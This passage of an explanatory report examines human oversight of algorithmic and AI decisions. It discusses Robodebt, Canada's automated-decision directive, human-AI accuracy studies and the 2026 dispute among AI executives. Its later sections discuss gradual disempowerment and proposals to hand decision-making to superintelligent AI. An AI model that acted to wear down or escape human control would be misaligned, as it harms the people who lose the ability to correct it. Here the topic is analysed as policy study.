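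The court could partly avoid this, because a score can change the outcome of close cases without deciding the others. But Green is right that warning judges about a tool's errors doesn't make the tool more accurate.

Reviewers can also be blamed for an algorithm's errors. Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Green accepts that they could have investigated more carefully, but their superiors had chosen to give them the system.

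### Green's two stages

In the first stage, the agency writes a report to justify the algorithm. Some uses would be off limits however accurate the tool was, including, in Green's view, police facial recognition. For other uses, whether the algorithm is justified depends on how much individual discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm has passed rigorous tests of accuracy and fairness, and outsiders can inspect it. The tests should be stricter when more is at stake.

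| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs a lot of discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mostly or only people decide; the algorithm helps only where research shows a benefit | Only people decide |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mostly or only the algorithm decides | Mostly or only people decide; the algorithm helps only where research shows a benefit |

Robodebt's income averaging belongs in the top left because calculating a debt takes little discretion and averaging was unreliable. To justify it under this scheme, the department would have had to test some averaged debts against payslips.

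If people will work with the algorithm, the agency also needs evidence that the combination works. Green suggests cheap online experiments with members of the public, followed by laboratory tests with the professionals who would use the tool. The agency should adopt the tool only if these tests suggest that decisions will improve. It should then keep monitoring the tool's use, for example by checking whether overrides show racial disparities.

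In the second stage, the agency publishes its report and seeks approval. Green offers two models. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, city departments must publish a report, discuss it at an open meeting and get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. For state and federal agencies, he suggests something like the American "notice-and-comment" procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, collects comments and explains how the final rule responds to them.

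These two models give the public very different amounts of power. Only the Cambridge model amounts to approval, because the council can refuse. Under notice-and-comment, the agency still makes the decision, although a court may object if the agency ignored the comments.

### Cost, delay and public participation

The testing would be affordable for a large agency. Suppose it wants to know whether human review cuts the error rate from 10% to 8%. With a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement, the number of cases it needs in each group, with and without review, is about:

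n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.10 and p₂ is 0.08, so n is about 3,200, or 6,400 cases in total. If an expert needs 15 minutes to establish the right answer in each case, checking them all takes 1,600 hours, roughly one person's working year. For a scheme as large as Robodebt, this would have been a tiny expense. A small town would have to rely on tests done elsewhere. To answer the same question about a group that makes up a tenth of the cases, an agency would need 64,000 cases chosen at random, or a sample that deliberately includes more of that group.

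Delay is a more serious problem, because if a tool prevents harm, people will suffer that harm while the agency waits for approval. Dane County's final trial results came four years after the county started showing its risk score in all eligible cases. Laboratory tests are faster, but they often leave out things that matter in practice, such as a recruiter's chance to phone an applicant.

One solution would be for a council to vote twice. It would first approve a short trial on real cases and say in advance what would count as failure, then vote on wider use once it had the results. Amsterdam's short pilot shows that a city can stop a project because of such results.

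The quality of the public's contribution is less certain. Green himself calls robust public participation an open challenge. Benefit claimants and defendants have the most to lose from a bad algorithm, but probably have less time for council meetings than vendors do. Amsterdam consulted a council that included welfare recipients, then went ahead despite the council's doubts.

A vote also doesn't protect a minority. Residents could knowingly approve a tool that wrongly flags a small, unpopular group twice as often as everyone else. The agency's report should therefore give error rates by group, and people should still be able to bring a discrimination claim after the public approves the tool.

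### Laux's institutionalised distrust

Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, builds on Green's argument but concentrates on the design of oversight. He borrows Piotr Sztompka's argument that people can trust a democracy partly because its institutions are built on distrust. Elections, independent courts and the separation of powers guard against incompetent or self-interested officials. Laux proposes six principles for taking similar precautions against the people who oversee AI, including reviewers of individual cases and the auditors and appeal bodies that act later.

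Officials in a democracy have to justify their authority. Laux would likewise require an agency to explain why it uses an AI system and to test whether the people overseeing it can do their job. He warns that the resulting reports may create an illusion of certainty about fairness, because people agree much less about what is fair than about what counts as an injury. In Amsterdam, for example, different measures of fairness conflicted.

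**Periodical mandates** for auditors correspond to terms of office. An auditor who hopes to be rehired has a reason to be lenient, so companies should have to change auditors from time to time. However, each new auditor has to learn the system.

**Collective decisions.** It is harder to corrupt a jury of twelve than a single juror. A group's members may also correct one another's errors, though they can make them worse too. The AI Act requires two people to verify a biometric match, but Laux thinks that a group needs at least three members to gain much from pooling their judgment. Adding a third person to the earlier example of biometric matching gives these error rates:

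| Who decides | False matches confirmed | True matches rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 20% | 10% |
| Two people, who must both confirm | 4% | 19% |
| Three people, by majority | 10.4% | 2.8% |

Three people make fewer mistakes overall. But if a false match could lead to an arrest, the two-person rule protects innocent people better.

**Limited competence of institutions.** "Competence" here means an institution's remit. As with the separation of powers, no oversight body should be able to keep expanding its own authority, and other bodies with similar technical skill should be able to check it. Laux suggests competition between oversight providers. But if AI companies choose and pay the provider, they may prefer a lenient one.

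**Justiciability and accountability.** People harmed by an AI system should be able to appeal or go to court. Laux also raises the possibility of making overseers liable for negligence. This is hard to reconcile with Green's concern about blame, unless the agency that chose the system is liable too.

**Transparency.** Organisations should disclose whether human involvement is real, whether the overseers use AI themselves, and how well they did when tested.

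Laux judges that all the applicable principles help with bad incentives, but that their effect on overseers' skill is less certain and rotation may reduce that skill. The principles therefore suit a case like Robodebt, in which officials gave the Ombudsman an untrue explanation, better than they suit mammography, in which conscientious radiologists miss cancers because the AI missed them.

### Canada's questionnaire

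The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* puts some of these ideas into practice. It covers systems that federal departments use to make decisions about people and businesses, or to help officials make them. It applies to systems developed or bought since April 2020, a date set in an earlier version. It covers simple rules as well as machine learning, so it would cover a scheme like Robodebt.

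According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers a system even if an officer makes the final decision. A Canadian department therefore can't avoid the directive by adding a token human step, as a company might try to do under Article 22 of the GDPR.

Before launching an algorithm, a department must complete and publish a questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. It has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards, worth up to 77. The risk score as a percentage of the maximum determines the impact level: up to 25% is Level I, up to 50% is Level II, up to 75% is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV.

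Imagine a system that looks for overpayments of a disability benefit and recommends whose payments to suspend. Its risk scores might be:

| Area | Maximum | Imagined score |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 13 |
| System | 17 | 10 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 9 |
| Type of decision | 8 | 2 |
| Impact on people | 52 | 31 |
| Data | 55 | 30 |
| **Total** | **169** | **95** |

A total of 95 is 56% of the maximum, which puts the system in Level III. The main requirements in the 2023 version of the directive were:

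| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside expert review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Public notice | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a published description of the system | Notice and a published description of the system |
| Human decision | Not required | Not required | A person makes the final decision | A person makes the final decision |
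| Staff training | None | Written documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation and recurring courses, with checks on completion |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

The department would therefore have to get an expert review and publish at least a summary of it before launch. It would also have to tell claimants about the system, train its staff, have an official decide each case, and get approval from the head of the department. Someone who lost the benefit would be entitled to an explanation.

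### How the scoring can weaken the safeguards

The same system could end up in Level II. If a department earns at least 80% of the points for safeguards, or 62 out of 77, it can deduct 15% from its risk score. That would reduce the system's score from 95 to about 81, or 48%. An official would no longer have to make the final decision, and the head of the department wouldn't have to approve the system.

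This makes some sense, because good institutional checks may protect people better than an official who looks at each file. But departments can earn the points through measures such as consultations and audit trails, without showing that errors have fallen.

The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring answer when they don't know the right one, so a system can look safer when its department knows less about it. If the imagined department didn't know the answers behind 12 of its 95 points, its score would fall to 83, or 49%, and the system would again be in Level II. A better rule would give unknown answers the highest score until the department finds the right ones.

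The weighting is also debatable, because the data questions are worth slightly more than the questions about effects on people. A system with the maximum scores for impact and type of decision, and no other points, would reach only 36%, which is Level II. A real system with such serious effects would probably score points elsewhere, but a simple rule applied to clean data could still do a lot of harm and get a fairly low score.

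### Compliance and recent changes in Canada

Departments answer the questionnaire themselves but may have to support their answers with documents. The Secretariat oversees compliance, but neither the directive nor the questionnaire gives figures on how many departments comply or whether decisions have improved. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, a consultation document, listed peer review and the timing of the assessments' release among the directive's challenges.

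The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* says that amendments in June 2025 increased transparency, made senior officials more accountable and strengthened testing and monitoring. The questionnaire has also grown since an earlier version, which had 51 questions about risk and 34 about safeguards.

A submission described in AIGS Canada's *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025) called for further measures, including continuous monitoring and mandatory safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It would be close to the report Green wants in his first stage.

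The directive already covers much of that stage, since departments must test for bias and consult their lawyers before launch. Unlike Green's proposal, though, it doesn't require evidence that officials can catch the system's errors, and even at Level IV, ministers approve the system rather than the public or parliament. Ministers' approval is a weak check if they are poorly informed. Australia's Cabinet approved Robodebt on the basis of a proposal that never mentioned averaging.

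### What reviewers need from their organisation

The European Data Protection Supervisor, or EDPS, lists 12 wrong assumptions about human oversight:

| Subject | Wrong assumptions |
|---|---|
| The system | It will meet only the conditions it was designed for; it will pass unusual cases to a person |
| People working with the system | It doesn't influence their judgment; a decision isn't automated if a person supervises it; they have real authority to decide; people and machines do better together; they have the means to override it; explanations improve oversight; oversight can make up for a poor system |
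| People's behaviour | They know what to do; they are able to do it; they have suitable intentions |

Poland's job centres illustrate the gap between formal and real authority. Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm sorted unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

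The EDPS's use of Robodebt is less convincing. Officers never reviewed many of the debts and lacked the information to spot the false ones, but the EDPS describes staff who had the power and understanding to override the system and put speed before accuracy.

Employers have to provide most of what a reviewer needs. The EDPS emphasises enough time, relevant expertise, decent working conditions and freedom to override the system without fear of punishment. Training should include real examples of the system's failures, because seeing them can reduce automation bias. When something goes wrong, the organisation should investigate the system and its procedures before blaming the reviewer.

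Airport security offers a way to check whether these conditions are working. Software inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable times and tells screeners whether they spotted them. A benefits office could similarly give its reviewers invented files, some with a wrong recommendation and some with a correct one, without affecting anyone's benefits. It would then know what share of the AI's errors the reviewers correct and what share of its correct recommendations they wrongly change. It could also put names typical of different ethnic groups on otherwise identical files and see whether the reviewers treat them differently. Invented files may be easier than real ones, so the results could overstate the reviewers' accuracy, but the office would still learn far more from them than from its override rate.

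### Financial regulators' doubts

Some financial regulators also question how much a human in the loop can do. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, suggested that retaining overall accountability is more important. This makes particular sense in trading, where software can act much faster than a person can review its actions.

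The Bank is also considering "kill switches" for trading, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026). Such a switch would be less useful in a benefits office, where claimants would go unpaid unless staff could still take over. At the higher impact levels, Canada's directive requires departments to have a plan for when the automated system is unavailable.

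## When the AI is more accurate than its reviewer

If an AI system is wrong in one case out of a hundred, its reviewer can correct that one error but could introduce a new one in any of the other ninety-nine cases. In experiments where the AI did better than people, the two together did worse on average than the AI alone. People have other reasons to keep authority over high-stakes decisions, but most of those reasons call for an institutional check rather than a reviewer on every case. In November 2026, the heads of several AI companies argued publicly about how much of that authority people should ever give up.

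### How good a reviewer has to be

In the earlier formula for review, e is the AI's error rate, c the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and w the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer spoils. Review lowers the error rate only if:

c/w > (1 − e)/e

| AI's error rate | c must be more than | Correct outputs a reviewer can afford to spoil, if they catch half the errors |
|---|---|---|
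| 15% | 5.7 times w | 1 in 11 |
| 5% | 19 times w | 1 in 38 |
| 1% | 99 times w | 1 in 198 |

If an AI is wrong in 1% of cases, a reviewer who wrongly changes more than about 1% of its correct outputs increases the total number of errors, even if they correct every mistake the AI makes.

The formula counts all errors equally, but some errors often do more harm than others. If each error the reviewer corrects would have done k times as much harm as each one they introduce, the threshold falls to (1 − e)/(ke). Suppose wrongly renewing a blood thinner is 20 times as bad as sending a patient to an unnecessary appointment. At an error rate of 1%, c then only has to be about five times w. Reviewing a very accurate system can therefore make sense when the reviewer mostly errs on the safe side. Review is harder to justify in bail decisions, where both kinds of error are serious.

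### Experiments with people, AI and both together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured how well people and AI performed separately and together. It compared them using g, a standardised measure that is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. A g of 0.5 is a medium-sized effect.

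| Comparison | g |
|---|---|
| Together, compared with people alone | +0.64 |
| Together, compared with the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

One set of experiments illustrates the last two rows. People classified pictures of birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI, while people who are bad at it don't.

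The comparison with "the better of the two" is slightly biased against the combination, because the better score in an experiment is sometimes better by luck. Luck is unlikely to explain the large gap in the last row. A more important limit is that in over 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments divided the task between people and the AI in advance.

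*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a later review by the same researchers, looks at generative AI and covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first review. AI agents carry out the review and update it. People and AI together again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (−0.35). The second figure comes from the minority of experiments that tested the AI by itself. Results were better when people and the AI did different parts of the work, but the experiments differed in other ways too, so dividing the work may not be the cause.

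### Doctors and language models

Studies of doctors mostly show the same pattern. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases, some with GPT-4 and some without. The median score was 76% for doctors who had GPT-4 and 74% for those who didn't. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues used the same format to test a more structured way of working. The doctor and a customised GPT-4 each assessed the case, then the system listed their agreements and disagreements and criticised both sets of diagnoses. The 70 doctors scored 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they gave their own first, compared with 75% using ordinary resources. The AI alone scored 87%, which wasn't significantly different from the scores of the doctors who used it. The structure seems to have removed most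 of the loss in accuracy, but the doctors showed no sign of improving on the AI.

The AI's opinion was also less independent than the researchers intended, which can make it a weaker check on the doctor's mistakes. In the cases they sampled, the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor went first, and 3% of the time when the AI went first. *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the system had instructions to analyse each case before considering the doctor's view.

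In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 doctors questions about skin conditions, then showed them an AI's answer with its sources and let them change their own. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts imply that the AI alone was right 87.5% of the time.

Those counts also give c and w. The doctors' final answers were right in 31 of the 92 cases where the AI was wrong, so c was about 34%. They were wrong in 67 of the 644 cases where the AI was right, so w was about 10%. At the AI's error rate of 12.5%, the doctors' review would have improved accuracy only if c were more than seven times w, and it was about three times w. The doctors did much better with the AI than without it, but patients would have been better off with the AI's answers alone.

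The AI's sources affected which of its errors the doctors caught. In 48 cases, a doctor began with the right answer and the AI gave a wrong one. When none of the sources seemed to support the wrong answer, doctors kept their own in 23 of 25 cases. When at least one source seemed to support it, doctors kept their own in only 8 of 23.

Hospitals are usually choosing between a doctor with an AI and a doctor without one, and the evidence on that choice is encouraging. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026), nine cardiologists assessed the records of 107 patients with suspected inherited heart disease. Specialists who didn't know which assessments had involved AI found significant errors in 13.1% of the AI-assisted assessments and 24.3% of the others. The trial had no AI-only group, so it doesn't show what the cardiologists added to the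 AI.

### Where people improved on the AI

The best result for combining human and AI review comes from court work. When a defendant in a debt case doesn't respond, an American court can give the creditor a default judgment, but its staff should first check that the claim meets the legal requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues built an AI system that checks each requirement and quotes the relevant passage from the case file, and tested it with 66 law students on real debt cases from Los Angeles (*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, 2026).

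Across seven requirements, students working alone were right about 88% of the time on average, the AI alone 93%, and students with the AI 94%. Students with the AI did better than the AI alone on six of the seven, but the differences weren't statistically significant. They were also about a quarter faster than students working alone.

The quotations probably helped because a reader can answer many of these questions by looking at the page. A medical source is harder to use this way, since it can be accurate and still not apply to the patient. The AI's lead over the students was also small.

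Worledge and colleagues tested the AI for bias by giving the defendants names typical of different races and sexes. Its accuracy varied by less than one percentage point. They did not repeat this test on the students' decisions, so the results don't show whether review would introduce bias.

The existing human process was not a high standard. The court had granted all 92 requests in a random sample, including six with defects that should have ruled out a judgment. Court staff spend about four minutes on a case, while the students had up to ten.

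Another approach keeps the human and AI judgments separate. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) found that this usually works better than showing people the AI's advice, because people don't distinguish well enough between good and bad advice. A person and the AI decide independently, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. For yes-or-no decisions this is a majority vote of two people and one AI. If a is the AI's accuracy, h is each person's accuracy, and their errors are independent, then:

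accuracy of the vote = h² + 2ah(1 − h)

When two people are each right 80% of the time, a majority vote between them and the AI is more accurate than the AI alone only if the AI's accuracy is below about 94%. Above that, the two people outvote the AI more often when it is right than when it is wrong.

### The case for removing the doctor

In an August 2026 essay in the medical journal *JAMA*, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors predict that AI could be ready to work autonomously in some areas of medicine by 2030, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). They argue that once AI is consistently better than doctors at a task, a doctor who corrects it "is likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance".

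Two of the essay's authors have financial interests in medical AI, but their argument fits the meta-analyses. Its weak point is the word "consistently", because most of the evidence comes from written or simulated cases, as they concede. In one comparison they cite, the doctors worked without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. All the trials above also used models that are now well behind the best, so they may understate what AI can do alone. The trials can't show whether a newer model would do as well with real patients, who leave things out and give confusing answers.

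A hospital could run a silent trial to find out whether an AI is more accurate than the hospital's doctors. If the AI did clearly better, both overall and in each large group of patients, accuracy alone would no longer justify letting a doctor overrule it in every case.

### One error, repeated everywhere

An AI with a low overall error rate can still be wrong often about a small group. Suppose an AI makes 100 errors in 10,000 decisions, and all of them fall on a group of 200 people. The overall error rate is 1%, but half the decisions about that group are wrong. A reviewer who handles 40 cases a week would see a member of the group less than once a week on average.

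This is a strong reason for institutional checks, such as comparing error rates by group and being able to switch the system off, but a weak reason for reviewing each case. Santoro, in *If human oversight fails, how can we build AI systems that don’t?*, gives the example of software that sends too many police officers to minority neighbourhoods. Overriding its recommendations one at a time does not fix the cause, which may be the training data or the way the designers measured risk.

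Shared models cause a related problem. An applicant whom one recruiter misjudges can apply elsewhere, but if every employer uses the same model, they could all misjudge the applicant in the same way. A reviewer at one company can't see this, but a regulator with results from several companies could.

### Reasons and appeals

People who lose a benefit or a job deserve to know why and to be able to challenge the decision. A person has to be available to hear the challenge, but needn't have reviewed the original decision.

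Human review also works better for appeals than for all decisions because a larger share of appealed decisions are wrong. Suppose an AI makes 100 errors in 10,000 decisions. Sixty of the people affected by the errors appeal, as do 198 of the 9,900 people who received correct decisions. The AI was wrong in 60 of these 258 cases, or 23%. Reviewing the appeals therefore reduces errors if the reviewer is more than 3.3 times as likely to correct a wrong decision as to overturn a correct one. If the reviewer checked all 10,000 decisions, that ratio would have to exceed 99.

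But 40 people never appeal, and Robodebt showed how high that number can go when a process is confusing. People also don't usually appeal decisions in their favour. A patient whose prescription an AI wrongly renewed may not know anything is wrong, so an agency also needs to check a random sample of approvals.

Giving reasons is harder because a language model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer, as research cited by Worledge and colleagues shows. People's explanations often have the same problem. An explanation that points to facts, such as a payment date on a particular page, is more useful because the person affected can check it.

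### Someone who is answerable

If an AI wrongly sends someone to jail, a person or an organisation should have to answer for it. This could be the official who approved the system or the company that sold it, even if neither saw the case. Holding the reviewer answerable instead can lead to the misplaced blame that Green describes.

### What accuracy leaves out

The remaining reason sometimes calls for a person on every case. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a test that other researchers had given to 61 American federal judges. A passenger hurt in a car crash was owed $750,000 for pain and suffering, but one of the two states involved capped such damages at $250,000. The task was to decide which state's law applied. GPT-5 chose the legally correct answer every time, while the judges did so 52% of the time.

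Posner and Saran warn against concluding that GPT-5 would be the better judge. In half the versions of the case, the law was a standard that left some room for discretion. Judges also sometimes depart from the letter of the law for the sake of justice, which may be part of how the law develops.

That defence doesn't fit this experiment very well. The researchers had made either the injured passenger or the driver more sympathetic, and one might expect judges who were pursuing justice to favour that person, but they didn't. With two possible answers, 52% is also about what random guessing would produce.

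The case for human review is stronger where people disagree about the aim of a decision. The Virginia judges who gave young offenders lighter sentences than their risk scores implied may have been right to do so, and an AI that never made that exception would have looked more accurate. If lawmakers can agree on such an exception, they can write it into the rules, and an institution can check that the AI follows it. If they can't agree, or if the exception depends on something that comes out only at the hearing, a person has to consider each case.

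Some people also believe that nobody should go to prison unless another person has judged them, whatever the error rates. This too requires a person in every case. If the AI really is more accurate, more people would be wrongly jailed or wrongly released as a result. Having a judge approve the AI's decision would not satisfy this belief, because it calls for the judge to hear the case and decide it.

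### Whether gradual steps can remove human control

People might lose control through staged introduction, even though it is meant to preserve it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that governments, companies and cultures serve people partly because these institutions depend on them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less need to respond to what people want. Competition pushes each organisation to continue replacing people, since those that retain slower and more expensive workers fall behind. Influence in one area also helps shape the others, as when companies use their wealth to change the law. People can lose control this way without any AI seizing power, and through steps that can each look sensible.

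This could happen to an agency that follows the usual four steps. Suppose it decides 10,000 cases a month with 200 officials. Its AI performs well at every stage, and eventually people review only 5% of cases, which takes ten officials. The agency still has the legal right to switch the system off, but ten officials can decide only 500 cases a month, so they would need 20 months to get through one month's work. They may also be out of practice. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* similarly argues that what matters is whether the reviewer could still do the job without the AI.

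The evidence an agency normally collects would not show that it was losing the ability to go back to relying less on the AI, because accuracy could improve at every step. The agency would have to make that ability a separate condition for each expansion of the AI's role, and pay for spare staff or a simpler backup system.

The larger claim about society is more speculative. Governments look after many people who don't work or fight, including pensioners and disabled people. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that those governments still depend on other people's labour. No country has yet tested what happens when a government doesn't depend on anyone's labour.

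Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, take a calmer view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to change how factories worked. They expect adoption in high-stakes settings to be slow even if AI improves quickly, because organisations have to change how they work and mistakes can do serious harm. They think people can and should stay in control, and that much of human work will be controlling AI. This control includes audits, monitoring and limits on what a system can do, as well as human review of its output.

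They also doubted that AI would far outperform trained people at many real tasks, which now looks less justified. On a test of doctoral-level science questions, experts score about 65% and the leading model in 2026 scores about 94%, according to the World Economic Forum. But their prediction about adoption doesn't depend on that doubt, and it fits Utah's prescription pilot well, which is still in its first phase after seven months.

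High stakes alone evidently don't slow adoption when an organisation wants to save money or lacks staff. Under Robodebt, the Australian government planned a 39-fold increase in reviews within a few years, and Swedish regions adopted AI for mammography before the final trial results because they were short of radiologists. Institutions can slow adoption, as Narayanan and Kapoor would want, but only if someone gives them the power to do so. Kulveit and colleagues would add that this power has to survive pressure from competitors.

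### The argument of November 2026

In an October 2026 lecture at Harvard, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, criticised what he called a "silent consensus" in the AI industry that machines will replace people as the driving force of society. "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable," he said, according to The Harvard Crimson's 2026 article *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*. In November, he published a version of the lecture on OpenAI's website as *The Silent Consensus*, with a note that the views were his own.

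*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 25 November, reported that a common view inside Anthropic was that humanity should give some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. According to people familiar with the company's internal discussions, some employees thought that people would hand over authority and in many cases should. The reasoning resembles the case for self-driving cars, which is that once AI is demonstrably safer than people, refusing to let it decide leads to avoidable deaths.

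Mills quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in February that "we really want to turn it over" to AI when a decision is "life-critical". Amodei also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Neither Wang nor Altman named Anthropic. A spokesperson for Anthropic told Axios that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight.

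Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to "surrender human free will". Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports his view that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He said Axios had blurred the difference between AI governing society and AI completing a task. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called the first "a terrible idea". His view of the second was "mixed". He thought more autonomy in tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software would often save lives, but that some uses might have to slow down or stop, including AI that builds more powerful AI with too little supervision.

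Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products", according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with him about the slogans. Axios told Newsweek that it stood by its reporting. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei's post didn't address his earlier remarks.

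Commentators disagreed about the denial. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found it consistent with Amodei's other public statements, but thought that none of the AI companies had a good plan for keeping people in control of superintelligent AI. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thought it reasonable to infer that he supported a handover, based on his writing and on more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

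The quoted positions are closer than they seem from the argument. Altman had also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", and both companies sell AI that does more and more work on its own. They also compete for the same customers, and Anthropic had gone public only the week before, so each had a commercial reason to look more responsible than the other.

Amodei's February remark is compatible with his denial if the "life-critical" cases are tasks, such as driving or reading a scan. But many high-stakes decisions are both a task and an act of government. Setting bail requires a prediction, which an AI may make better than a judge, but it also uses the state's power to jail someone. One way to apply the distinction would be to have an AI make the prediction, have elected lawmakers decide how much risk justifies jail, and let a court overturn the result. Whether this kept AI from governing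 in practice would depend on the court having enough judges, with enough experience deciding bail themselves, to take the decisions back.
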